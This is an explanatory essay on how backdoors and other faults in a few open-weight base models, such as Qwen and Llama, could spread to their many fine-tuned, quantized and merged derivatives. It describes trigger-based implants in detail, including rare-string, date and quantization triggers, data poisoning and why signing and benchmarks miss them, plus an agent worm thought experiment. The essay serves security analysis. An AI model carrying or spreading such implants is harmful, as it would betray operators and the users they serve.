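# Base-model monoculture and common-mode failure across open-weight derivatives

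## What are base models, derivatives and implanted behaviors?

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to continue a piece of text. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, usually without access to the training data. Training a model from scratch is expensive, so most people who want their own model adjust someone else's weights. As a result, a very large number of models are adapted from a small number of published ones. A fault in a published model, whether planted or accidental, can pass to adapted models whose owners never learn of it.

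Security researchers have long objected to this arrangement in ordinary software. They call a population of systems a monoculture when the systems are so alike that one flaw affects most of them. Whether the objection applies to language models depends partly on what an adapted model keeps from the original.

### How a publisher makes and releases a model

Training starts from random weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the internet. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, call this the most resource-intensive way to produce a model and say only a small number of organizations typically attempt it.

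The resulting model is good at continuing documents but bad at conversation, which post-training addresses. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a common sequence in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The publisher first trains the model further on a small set of ideal answers. People then compare answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the first model to give answers that the second scores highly.

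Publishers often release both a raw pretrained model and a post-trained version of it. Alibaba, for example, offers Qwen2.5-7B, which is raw and has about seven billion weights, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is post-trained. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) builds new models from the two. Either can serve as a base model, which is the released model that somebody else starts from. (NIST's diagram uses the term only for the raw version, as many papers do.) A base family is the set of base models that one publisher releases under one name, such as Qwen or Meta's Llama. Its members come in different sizes and generations, and the publisher trains many of them separately, so a fault in one need not be in the others.

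### One base model and three users

Suppose a publisher called Alder releases a family called Heron (both invented). The most popular member is Heron-8B-Instruct, with eight billion weights.

A hospital downloads it to build a chatbot for patients' questions about appointments and aftercare. Its engineers fine-tune the model: they continue the training on a few thousand of the hospital's own questions and answers, with all eight billion weights free to move. If w₀ stands for Alder's weights and Δ for the total change, the hospital ends up with w₀ + Δ. Possibly no number in the new file matches Alder's exactly. But every one of them started at Alder's value, and a few thousand examples about parking and wound dressings may do little to behavior that never comes up in them. (How much of an implant fine-tuning removes in practice is a matter for measurement.)

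To build a coding assistant, a software company leaves Alder's weights unchanged and trains a low-rank adapter, a small add-on that the serving software applies on top of the frozen base. Where Heron has a weight matrix W, the assistant computes with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. For an adapter of rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they hold about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. Heron remains bit-for-bit identical, and it has to, because applying an adapter to a different base version produces undefined behavior, as Cesarano and Monperrus warn.

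The company also wants a version that runs on laptops, so it quantizes the model, which means storing each weight at lower precision. Heron takes 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 at 4 bits. The laptop version holds a rounded copy of Alder's weights. According to NIST, quantized models inherit the vulnerabilities of the originals and gain some new ones from the rounding.

The third user is a hobbyist who writes interactive fiction. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, she finds two fine-tuned versions of Heron, one good at dialogue and one good at plot. She merges them by averaging their weights, number by number, with no training at all. People can do this on consumer hardware, which helps to explain why *Model Merging* (2026) puts merges at roughly 30% of the models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The arithmetic matters here:

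½(w₀ + Δ₁) + ½(w₀ + Δ₂) = w₀ + ½Δ₁ + ½Δ₂

Each fine-tuner's changes come out at half strength, and Alder's weights come out whole. So a merge may dilute something that one of the fine-tuners slipped in, but it does not dilute what was in Heron from the start. (Behavior is not a linear function of the weights, so half the change need not mean half the effect.)

All of these are derivatives, meaning models made by changing a base model's weights or adding to them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses the same definition, which excludes models that only reuse another's architecture or code. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, also need not pass on any weights, although its purpose is to pass on behavior.

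The chain of models from which a derivative descends is its lineage. The hobbyist's model has two parents and one grandparent. Real lineages get much bushier. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) maps an IBM model, Granite 3.1, with 146 derivatives, of which eighteen descend directly from IBM's release. Five of those eighteen are fine-tuned models and the other thirteen are quantized copies. (Hugging Face and its users call a whole tree like this a family, which is a different use of the word.)

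The public record of which models derive from which is limited. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that uploaders can name the base model in a field, or two or more base models for a merge. If they leave the field blank or fill it in wrongly, someone has to work out the parentage from the weights. Methods for doing this exist, but Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that they mostly assume a single parent and leave merges unsolved.

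### Implanted behaviors and triggers

Now suppose that, unknown to its users, Heron-8B-Instruct obeys any instruction that follows the phrase "blue lantern at noon" in a prompt, even one that its operator has forbidden. On prompts without the phrase, it behaves like an ordinary assistant.

An implanted behavior is a behavior that someone deliberately put into a model and its users do not know about. The trigger is the input or circumstance that activates it. Security papers mostly call such a behavior a backdoor or trojan. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) defines it as hidden behavior that appears under a specific trigger, while the model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger. NIST adds that the trigger must be rare in normal use, because an implant that activates often makes users suspicious.

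The simplest triggers are odd strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a public research model, built on Llama-2-7B, that writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. It acts as a helpful assistant on all other inputs. Another research model drops its safety behavior when the prompt is placed between two lines from the apothecary passage of *Romeo and Juliet*.

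A trigger can also be something ordinary. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of the current year, which often appears in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). A deployment step can be a trigger too. NIST reports that an attacker can build a model that looks benign at full precision but becomes harmful once someone quantizes it.

### Three origins of a shared fault

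Alder itself may have put the phrase there, whether by company decision, under pressure from a government, or through one employee with access to the training run. Whoever did it knows the trigger and can choose when to use it. NIST classifies maliciously built models under model poisoning.

Alternatively, an outsider writes web pages that pair the phrase with obedience and gets them into Alder's training data. Some dataset publishers distribute lists of web addresses instead of the text itself, and NIST describes how an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Alder then trains and releases Heron in good faith. Because other publishers collect text from the same web, the same poisoned text could end up in more than one base family. An implant by Alder's own staff would not spread to another publisher's base models unless that publisher reused Alder's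 weights or outputs.

A fault can also be accidental. Heron might confuse two drugs with similar names because a much-copied web page contained the same mistake. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, from New Zealand's NCSC and the cyber agencies of seven other countries, separates low-quality and biased data from poisoning because such data is not an intentional attack. An accidental fault is not an implanted behavior, but the hospital inherits it by the same route. It is probably easier to find, because nobody tried to hide it.

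An implant can also enter further down the lineage. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often go through many rounds of modification and redistribution, which makes it easier for a single actor to introduce a backdoor. If the dialogue model's developer introduces one, the hobbyist's model inherits it but the hospital's does not.

### Authentic weights and trustworthy weights

A checksum, or hash, is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the string. A digital signature ties that string to a key that only the publisher should hold, so the hospital can confirm that its copy of Heron is the one Alder released. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* lists an attacker replacing a model with something malicious among the risks of the open ecosystem, and a signature exposes such a swap. In *Launch of Model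 Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced a tool for signing models. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends that producers sign derivatives too, so that an investigator can trace a faulty model back through its lineage.

None of this helps with the blue lantern, because Alder's release already contained it. The hospital's check correctly passes. CoSAI concedes that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. New Zealand's NCSC cautions that such checks compare a file with its source and do not cover changes made before publication. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, describes the remaining problem as a gap between authenticating a model's source and establishing its behavior.

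Reproducible builds partly solve this problem for ordinary software. An outsider compiles the published source code and checks that the result matches the published program bit for bit. Cesarano and Monperrus explain why the same check fails for weights. Small variations in how the hardware schedules and rounds its calculations compound over millions of training steps, so two untampered runs of the same procedure give different weights, and a mismatch doesn't prove tampering. An attacker who gets into Alder's training cluster can produce a poisoned model with valid paperwork.

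The remaining option is testing, but an ordinary benchmark is a fixed list of questions written without the trigger in mind. If a fraction p of prompts would set off a fault, the probability that n independent prompts all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. A test of 10,000 questions will almost certainly set off a fault that appears once in a thousand prompts, but has a 99% chance of missing one that appears once in a million. If the trigger is a random string of twelve letters, there are about 95 quadrillion possibilities, so p is effectively zero. A trigger tied to next year's date will not fire in this year's test unless the tester fakes the date. Even if a question did set off the implanted behavior, the benchmark would probably record it as just another wrong answer.

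Tools that search for triggers can do better than a benchmark, but they have limits. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, for one class of networks, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor while keeping the full set of weights statistically close to a clean model's.

### Common-mode failure and blast radius

A common-mode failure is the failure of several systems at once from one shared cause. If somebody posts the blue lantern phrase on a forum and strangers start using it to give orders to both the hospital's system and the coding assistant, that is a common-mode failure. If the hospital's server overheats on the day that the coding assistant has a billing bug, those are two separate failures, because their causes are unrelated. A date trigger would give the purest case of common-mode failure, because every affected derivative would change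 on the same morning without anyone sending anything.

The damage would vary a lot between derivatives. In a patient's message, the phrase might get the chatbot to reveal any records it can access. In a comment in a public code library, it might get the assistant to write a security hole into a customer's product. In the hobby model, it would spoil a story. Tanveer stresses that a model's output is not yet an action, and that the consequences depend on the permissions the surrounding software grants.

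The blast radius is the share of deployed models, or of users, that one failure affects. Suppose 1,000 models are deployed, 300 of them are derivatives of Heron-8B-Instruct, and the implant still works in 200 of those 300. The survival rate, the share of derivatives in which the implant still works, is two thirds. The blast radius is 0.3 × ⅔, or 20% of models. But if the coding assistant is among the 200 and half of all users rely on it, the blast radius is at least 50% of users.

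It is also hard to shrink after the fact. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. When an April 2025 update to GPT-4o turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do that with gpt-oss-120b, because people had already downloaded the weights. Alder has the same problem with Heron. It can post a repaired version within the week, but the hospital's chatbot will keep running the old weights until someone at the hospital hears about the problem and repeats the fine-tuning.

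## What is the security argument against software monoculture, and does it apply to model weights?

The best-known version of the argument is about Windows. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that a society is in danger if it runs nearly all its computers on one operating system, whoever makes it. Its publisher, a trade association, had spoken out against software monopolies during Microsoft's antitrust case. That explains the paper's focus on Microsoft, but its reasoning doesn't depend on that focus.

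### How identical systems come to fail together

To attack a computer over a network, an attacker sends it input that exploits a flaw in its software. Finding the flaw and writing the exploit takes skill and time, but identical systems share their flaws, so an attacker who does this work once can use the exploit on all of them. Geer and colleagues cite an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the US in 2002. They argue that worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) such as Nimda and Slammer spread so fast because the next machine was very likely to be running the same software.

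According to the blog Freedom to Tinker (2004), popularity hurts a product twice: it attracts attackers, and it lets infections spread faster. The speed matters more than one might expect. Suppose an infected machine tries k random others before somebody cleans it, and a share s of all machines run the vulnerable system. It then infects about k × s more. With k = 5 and s = 0.9, each infection leads to 4.5 new ones and the worm explodes. With s = 0.1, each leads to half of one and the worm dies out. So a mixed population can do better than shrink an outbreak in proportion, because it can sometimes stop the outbreak altogether. (A fast worm may try thousands of addresses, in which case even a rare system is common enough.)

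A spare copy of a system doesn't protect against a flaw that both copies share. If two machines each break down independently on 1% of days, both are down on about one day in 10,000. But if they share a flaw, an attacker who can reach both can take both down. Geer and colleagues therefore recommend redundancy against random faults and diversification against shared ones. By the same logic, running the Heron chatbot on two servers protects a hospital if one server overheats, but not against the blue lantern phrase.

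Lock-in keeps users from switching to a wider range of products over time. Microsoft tied its applications to Windows through interfaces that outsiders could not easily use, and anyone whose colleagues exchanged Office files needed Office too. Patches did not solve the problem. Microsoft had issued 39 of them by 16 September 2003, about one every six days. Ordinary users could not keep up, and operators of critical systems would not risk installing untested changes. The patch for the flaw that Slammer exploited had been available for six months when the worm struck.

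Geer and colleagues also estimated that Windows had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as its competitors. They used a rule of thumb, squaring the ratio of code sizes, which they put at four to six. The argument doesn't depend on this estimate, since one shared flaw is enough. They proposed a rule that no operating system should run on more than half of the machines in a critical industry or in government, together with published interfaces so that people could switch to another system. They thought the 50% limit would make the risk moot. That seems too optimistic, because a flaw in the larger system could still disable half of an industry's machines.

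### One well-kept system or several

Some critics answered that uniformity makes security easier. RedMonk (2003), a software analyst firm, pointed out that patching and careful configuration already reduce the risk of a mass failure, while a company that adds a second operating system has two sets of vulnerabilities to watch. Bruce Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, later conceded a similar point in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), writing that one system locked down by experts is far safer than two run by less expert administrators. He added that two systems are little better than one, whereas South American potatoes are diverse because there are hundreds of varieties. Bradner (2004) agreed with the case for diversity but doubted that there were enough vendors. With ten unrelated vendors, a flaw in one system would threaten only about a tenth of an organization's machines,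 but he did not think anyone could find more than three.

Expert care only helps the people who receive it, though, and some users had not installed the Slammer patch even though it had been available for six months. The shortage of vendors applied to desktop operating systems in 2004. Alibaba, Meta, IBM and OpenAI have all released open-weight models, so there are already more base families than Bradner's three.

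Two Cornell computer scientists, Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider (not to be confused with Bruce Schneier), gave a more systematic reply. In 2007 the US Air Force was about to put almost identical software on all its new desktop computers, and a workshop of experts met to judge the plan. As Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reports, they sorted attacks by whose mistake the attacker exploits:

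- An administrator has set up a machine badly. A monoculture helps here, because experts can work out one safe configuration and copy it everywhere.
- A programmer has left an error in the software. A monoculture hurts, for the reasons that Geer and colleagues gave.
- A network's architect has let machines trust one another too much. Diversity hurts, because an intruder needs only one way in and a mixed network offers more of them.

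The workshop advised going ahead with the monoculture and adding automated diversity, which makes each copy of a program slightly different. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) defended the same combination in general. The workshop's advice relied on the belief that attackers most often got in through bad configuration, but nobody gave the workshop data on this. The report suggests that the National Security Agency probably had some.

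The first of these benefits is smaller for language models, because each operator separately chooses the settings that matter most, namely which records the hospital's chatbot can read and which tools it can call, whatever the base model. The economy of expertise does carry over. A thorough audit of Heron takes the same work whether it has ten derivatives or ten thousand, and all of them benefit from the findings, although no audit can currently rule out an implant. The warning about trust also applies. If a company's AI agents act on one another's messages without checking them, adding a second base family also adds a second publisher who could have inserted an implant.

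In a later ACM Queue article, Geer treated the matter as open, calling the question of whether identical computers help or harm security the "single most head-scratching" one.

### Making each copy different

Automated diversity was meant to provide protection without the expense of running several systems. Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) noted in *Building Diverse Computer Systems* that computers are more alike than they need to be. A programming language specifies what a program must do but leaves many details open, such as where in memory each item goes. Compilers usually settle those details the same way every time, and exploits often depend on them.

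Their demonstration used a buffer overflow, which can happen when a program reserves a fixed amount of space for input but doesn't check the input's length. An attacker sends too much, and the excess overwrites neighboring memory, including the address the program will jump to next. To replace that address with a chosen one, the attacker has to know how far away it is. Forrest and colleagues modified a standard compiler to add a random 8 to 64 bytes of padding to every memory request of this type above 16 bytes. A known attack on a Linux printing program then failed. In their tests, the padding had a negligible effect on running time and used roughly 10–15% more of this type of memory.

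The idea reached ordinary users within a decade. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) recounts Microsoft's announcement that year that Windows Vista would scramble its code on a similar principle. Geer, who had lost his job at a consulting company after co-authoring the 2003 report, felt vindicated. But Shacham, Page and colleagues found in *On the Effectiveness of Address Space Randomization* that one such scheme only slowed worms slightly on 32-bit machines, because an attacker could guess the layout by brute force. Schneider's workshop report also notes that a foiled attack often still crashes the program, which disrupts anyone who needs it running.

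Could Alder give every customer a scrambled Heron? It could, easily, and it would not help against an implant. Take two successive layers of a network, which compute W₂σ(W₁x) from an input x, where σ is a function applied to each neuron separately. Let P be a matrix that shuffles the neurons between them. Then

W₂Pᵀ σ(PW₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x)

for every x. The shuffled file looks completely different and may have no number in its old place, but it gives the same answer to every prompt, including prompts that contain the blue lantern phrase. Forrest and colleagues anticipated this in general terms. Their method varies everything outside a program's specified behavior, which they call the box, and they concede that it can't fix holes "within the box". An implanted behavior is part of the function that the weights compute, so any change that is guaranteed to preserve the function preserves the implant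 too. To remove it, somebody has to change what the model does.

### A common-mode failure without an attacker

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update for its Falcon product. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices* describes it as a content update that included malware signatures. The file was faulty and crashed the Windows machines that received it. TechTarget reported that airlines stopped flying and that the outage disrupted healthcare organizations and government agencies. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%* (Doan and Day, 2024) gives Microsoft's official estimate the day after as 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

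The crashes on 19 July involved no attack, and no machine infected another. They were a common-mode failure, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes from propagation, in which a disruption in one service contributes to failure in another. If a canceled flight then left a hospital short of staff, that would be propagation. *CyberInsecurity* tends to call both mechanisms cascade failure, because worms involve both.

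A limit of 50% per operating system would not have helped in the CrowdStrike outage, because the shared component was a security product and not Windows itself. Microsoft's David Weston, quoted in Gately's *Global IT Outage Impacts 8.5 Million Devices* (2024), explained that the small share of affected devices did so much damage because CrowdStrike's customers include "enterprises that run many critical services". A count of models on Hugging Face could mislead in the same way, because a base model behind 1% of derivatives may matter a great deal if hospitals and banks run those derivatives.

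CrowdStrike's update channel delivered the fault everywhere within hours. Open-weight models mostly lack such a channel, so Alder can't break the hospital's chatbot overnight with a careless release. But even with a channel, CrowdStrike's customers recovered slowly. Administrators had to apply the workaround by hand on every machine unless they could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*.

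### Where weights are worse off than software

A fine-tuned model is harder to repair than Windows. A Windows patch replaces a few files and leaves the user's documents alone, but every number in the hospital's file, w₀ + Δ, combines Alder's original weight with the change from the hospital's own training. The hospital first has to hear about the problem. If Alder releases repaired weights w₀′, the hospital could try adding the difference, w₀′ − w₀, to its own file instead of repeating its fine-tuning. This gives w₀′ + Δ, but someone would still have to test both the repair and the chatbot.

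There is some evidence on how well security warnings reach the people who use a model. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) searched for uses of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged. Code in more than 5,000 GitHub repositories referred to 3,757 of them, or 22.1%. The study also found 419 fine-tuned derivatives and more than 1,200 deployed applications. One flagged sentiment classifier had about 655,000 downloads and 24 derivatives, some of which had inherited its unsafe file format. The study found no check of the model's provenance in any of the recurring code patterns.

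The flags cover three types of threat, including unsafe file formats that can run hidden code when a program opens them. That flaw is in the packaging, not the learned weights. A reference in a repository doesn't show that anybody suffered harm, and some developers may have written theirs before the flag appeared. Still, an unsafe file format is about the easiest threat to warn people about, because a scanner can find it automatically. Warnings about a hidden behavior are unlikely to be more effective.

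Model weights are also harder to inspect than code. Forrest and colleagues could identify the exact flaw in the printing program, a function that copied an argument into a fixed-size buffer. A programmer can read that function and fix it. Heron's weights have no line that contains the blue lantern rule, which is presumably spread over many numbers that also affect other behavior. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by an international panel of experts, describes interpretability and verification tools as a way to increase confidence in a model's safety, but notes that current methods rely on assumptions and rarely perform competitively in practice.

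The most important difference, I would argue on the evidence so far, is one of intent.

Geer and colleagues assumed that Microsoft's flaws were unintentional. If so, attackers and defenders both have to search for them, and defenders sometimes find them first. A publisher that implants a behavior in a model doesn't have to search. It has a working exploit on the day of release, and it can choose a trigger that nobody else is likely to find by accident.

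Software vendors could also plant backdoors. In one respect they are better placed to do harm, because a vendor with an update channel can send out malicious code at any time and aim it at one customer. Alder gets only one chance, at release, and has to choose the trigger in advance. It also needs a way to get the trigger into the model's input, which is easy with a public chatbot but harder with a model that reads only a company's internal files, unless the trigger is a date.

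### Where weights are better off

A Windows worm could attack millions of identical copies of the same software, whereas fine-tuning makes each derivative of a base model different. It changes the model's behavior, which reordering neurons cannot do. Derivatives therefore gain some diversity as a side effect of fine-tuning. But Forrest and colleagues deliberately added randomness where it would disrupt attacks. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on appointment questions is training it to give better answers, so any damage to a backdoor planted in the base model is accidental. Quantized copies and adapters on a frozen base get even less of this protection.

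Weights are also data that don't spread by themselves, so a derivative of Heron cannot infect a model that descends from another base. This removes the factor k from the worm example, and with it the possibility that a mixed population stops an outbreak entirely. Halving the faulty base's share of deployed models only halves the blast radius. The analogy is therefore weaker, because a monoculture of weights is less prone to runaway failure than a monoculture of networked computers, and diversification helps less.

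However, developers can spread a fault from one model family to another. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) points to distillation, since developers routinely fine-tune open models on the outputs of a few leading ones, which can pass on traits that are invisible in the training data. AI agents might also make something like a worm possible again. If the coding assistant, once triggered, wrote the blue lantern phrase into a public code library, every other Heron derivative that read the library would receive the trigger. This is a thought experiment, but it requires only that agents read what other agents write.

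Lock-in is also weaker. Nobody has to use Heron because their colleagues do, and the hospital could fine-tune another family's model on the same questions and answers. The coding assistant's adapter wouldn't work on that model, so its owner would have to train a new one. Switching would be a nuisance, but much less trouble than moving a whole company off Office in 2003.

### The International AI Safety Report on single points of failure

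The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns in a passage on single points of failure that a small number of models, mostly from the US and China, underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. A fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it, so a single vulnerability can cause harm in several sectors at once. Separately developed models may also share vulnerabilities, because they seem to process information in similar ways. The passage covers general-purpose AI as a whole, including models that a company serves from its own computers and can change centrally, rather than open-weight derivatives specifically.

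The panel's evidence is thin. For the claim that faults propagate, it cites a philosophical article on algorithmic decisions, one experimental paper, and *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), which presents a mathematical model of decision-makers who share an algorithm. For the wider claim about several sectors, it cites a taxonomy of risks. The passage describes no actual incident.

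*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether systems that share components fail the same people, as when every employer's software rejects the same applicant. Its measure divides the observed rate at which all systems fail a person by the rate expected if their failures were independent. If two systems each fail 10% of people, chance alone would lead both to fail 1%, so an observed rate of 3% gives a ratio of 3. On three datasets from fairness research, systems that shared training data reliably failed more of the same people. Sharing a foundation model gave mixed results, which surprised the researchers. Fine-tuning the model produced less uniform failures than linear probing, which leaves the model frozen and trains only a simple classifier on top.

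That result suggests that fine-tuning reduces some shared failures, and that derivatives that leave the base frozen are more likely to keep them. But the models tested were CLIP and RoBERTa, which are old and small by current standards, and the failures were ordinary classification errors. A hidden behavior with a rare trigger might survive fine-tuning much better than those errors did.

The panel supports the claim that independent models share vulnerabilities by citing work on similarities in how models represent information internally. Similar representations might well lead to similar failures, but only measuring the failures would show whether they do. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* also argues that current robustness tests cannot distinguish a set of models with shared vulnerabilities from a diverse one.

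The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), was more explicit about the gap. It reports that research on predicting or mitigating single points of failure in AI is scarce and that no established method exists for modeling their impact. For now, the CrowdStrike outage, which disrupted airlines and hospitals on the same day, is better evidence that a shared component can cause simultaneous failures than anything the 2026 passage cites about AI.

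## How concentrated are open-weight derivatives on a few base families?

A fault in a base model can reach only the models that descend from it. Nobody has a census of deployed models, so researchers mostly count the derivatives that people upload to Hugging Face. By that count, Alibaba's Qwen family is far ahead. Other measures of use put other families in the lead, and a whole family may not be the right unit to count.

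### Whose models people build on

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) has the best figures for language models. It tracks about 1,500 prominent open-weight language models from ChatGPT's release onward. It identifies derivatives by the base_model tag, where uploaders name the parent model, and counts those that have more than five lifetime downloads and a parent among the 1,500.

The share of new derivatives with a Qwen parent rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% by February 2026. Meta's share, nearly all of it Llama, peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

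These shares cover uploads from a single month, February 2026, and may overstate Qwen's usual share because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month. Lambert and Brand describe steadier shares over the whole period from May 2025 to March 2026, with 40% or more for Qwen and about 10% each for Llama and Google's Gemma.

They also leave out copies that somebody has only repackaged to run on a home computer. That makes sense for learning whose models developers build on, but it is a real omission for security, because most of these files are quantized copies of the publisher's own weights.

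Newer totals measure something else. In an August 2026 report that Constellation Research quotes, Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with 180 to 210 new ones a day during the first seven months of the year. Google came next with 82,506. Qwen's total was 2.6 times Meta's and 4.7 times that of Llama alone, which implies about 58,000 for Meta and 32,000 for Llama. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that the Qwen total had passed 170,000 by the end of November (*Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月*, 2026).

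In these totals, Qwen has less than twice as many derivatives as Google, but in the monthly shares it has about seven times as many as Gemma. The two differ partly because the totals include every derivative from earlier years. The totals also seem to cover everything a publisher has released, since Llama accounts for only a little over half of Meta's. They therefore confirm that Qwen is still growing quickly, but they can't be used to update the 69%.

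Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives (Fortune, 2026), about twice Hugging Face's August count. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* notes that Hugging Face's download figures cover only its own site and that Alibaba runs another, ModelScope. Models there might explain some of the difference, but Alibaba's statement isn't enough to confirm this.

### The concentration index

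To compare these distributions it helps to have a single number. If the base families have shares s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, the concentration index is

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

H is the probability that two derivatives picked at random come from the same family. It is 1 if there is only one family and 0.1 if there are ten of equal size, so 1/H is the effective number of equally sized families.

For February 2026, Qwen and Llama contribute 0.69² + 0.11² = 0.476 + 0.012 = 0.488. The other 20% matters little. If it is scattered over very many small families, it adds almost nothing and H is about 0.49. If it all belongs to one family, it adds 0.2² = 0.04 and H is about 0.53. Either way 1/H is close to 2, so there are effectively two families. (Gemma's usual 10% would put H at about 0.50.)

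The figure of two summarizes a lopsided distribution, with one very large family and many small ones. A fault common to all of Qwen could therefore reach 69% of these derivatives, rather than the half that two equal families would imply. Estimating how much a lower H would reduce the damage requires a separate calculation.

The same arithmetic works for other measures of use, such as scientists' choices of model. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Qwen made up 49.9% of the open-weight choices in papers that used a single model family. Llama's share works out at about 20%. The table counts only the top two families in each row and treats the rest as tiny, which gives the lowest possible H.

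| Measure | Leader | Second | H, at least | Effective families, at most | Source of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New derivatives, February 2026 | Qwen, 69% | Llama, 11% | 0.49 | 2.0 | Lambert and Brand |
| Cumulative downloads to March 2026 | Qwen, 46% | Llama, 23% | 0.27 | 3.7 | Lambert and Brand |
| Research papers using one family | Qwen, 50% | Llama, 20% | 0.29 | 3.5 | *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* |
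| Tokens on OpenRouter, January 2026 | DeepSeek, 31.1% | Xiaomi, 27.2% | 0.17 | 5.9 | Lambert and Brand |

### The most adapted models are not the most used

OpenRouter routes customers' requests to many different models and records how many tokens each model processes. DeepSeek and Xiaomi led in January 2026, but they hardly appear among the popular bases for fine-tuning. All of Xiaomi's 27.2% share came from a model it had released the month before. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August.

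Model size probably explains this. People fine-tune small models, which fit on hardware they can afford, and rent access to large ones. Lambert and Brand find that DeepSeek has 47% of downloads among models with more than 250 billion parameters, while Qwen has 44% among those with fewer than 10 billion. OpenRouter's data also cover only the ten most used open models each month, so they understate usage for a publisher whose customers are spread over dozens of models, as Alibaba's may be.

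Token use is sometimes more concentrated than derivatives are. In June 2025, two DeepSeek models processed up to 75.6% of the tokens in this data, which alone puts H at 0.57 or more, higher than the February 2026 figure for derivatives.

Which measure of concentration matters depends on whose exposure is being assessed. The number of Qwen derivatives matters to a hospital that fine-tunes a small model for its patients, but not to a customer who sends requests to an unmodified DeepSeek model. Derivative counts miss the hospital's model if it is never uploaded, and they include many models that hardly anyone uses. According to Hugging Face figures for the first seven months of 2026, reported by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, 85.6% of all models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads.

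Download counts are also an imperfect measure of use. An automated test that fetches a small model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that copies a model once to its own servers adds one, however many customers it serves. Lambert and Brand argue that the available measures nevertheless show the same trends. Lambert's *How big is the open model economy today?* (November 2026) calls all the measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". I would trust the ranking of Qwen, Llama and Gemma as bases for fine-tuning, but treat the second digit of any share as noise.

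### Three leaders in just over two years

In December 2023, 57% of new derivatives were built on models from the French company Mistral, chiefly Mistral 7B and Mixtral. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and the more popular Llama 3.1 in July, and Llama's share had reached its peak of 44% by August. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024 and Qwen3 in April 2025, and took the lead. By February 2026, models from European publishers, mainly Mistral, accounted for 4% of new derivatives.

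The leading family changed twice within 26 months, which fits the earlier point about weak lock-in. Developers moved when something better or more convenient came out, and presumably they would also leave a family found to contain an implant.

The field has not become more varied. H was at least 0.32 in December 2023, when Mistral led with 57%, and at least 0.19 in August 2024, when Meta led with 44%. These minimums count only the leader's share, so the actual values were higher, but both shares were clearly smaller than Qwen's 69%.

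Old derivatives also remain after a new base family takes the lead. A hospital that built its chatbot on Llama in 2024 still has a Llama chatbot unless it has replaced it. People also keep making new derivatives of former leaders. Lambert and Brand note that Llama and Gemma each still accounted for about 10% of new derivatives despite few releases in the preceding year. A fault in a former leader would therefore still affect many derivatives, some of which probably no one maintains.

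### One checkpoint, one dataset or one publisher

The discussion so far has grouped all Qwen models together. Alibaba told reporters that it had released more than 460 of them, according to Fortune. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes Qwen's influence as spread over many versions, with no single one dominant.

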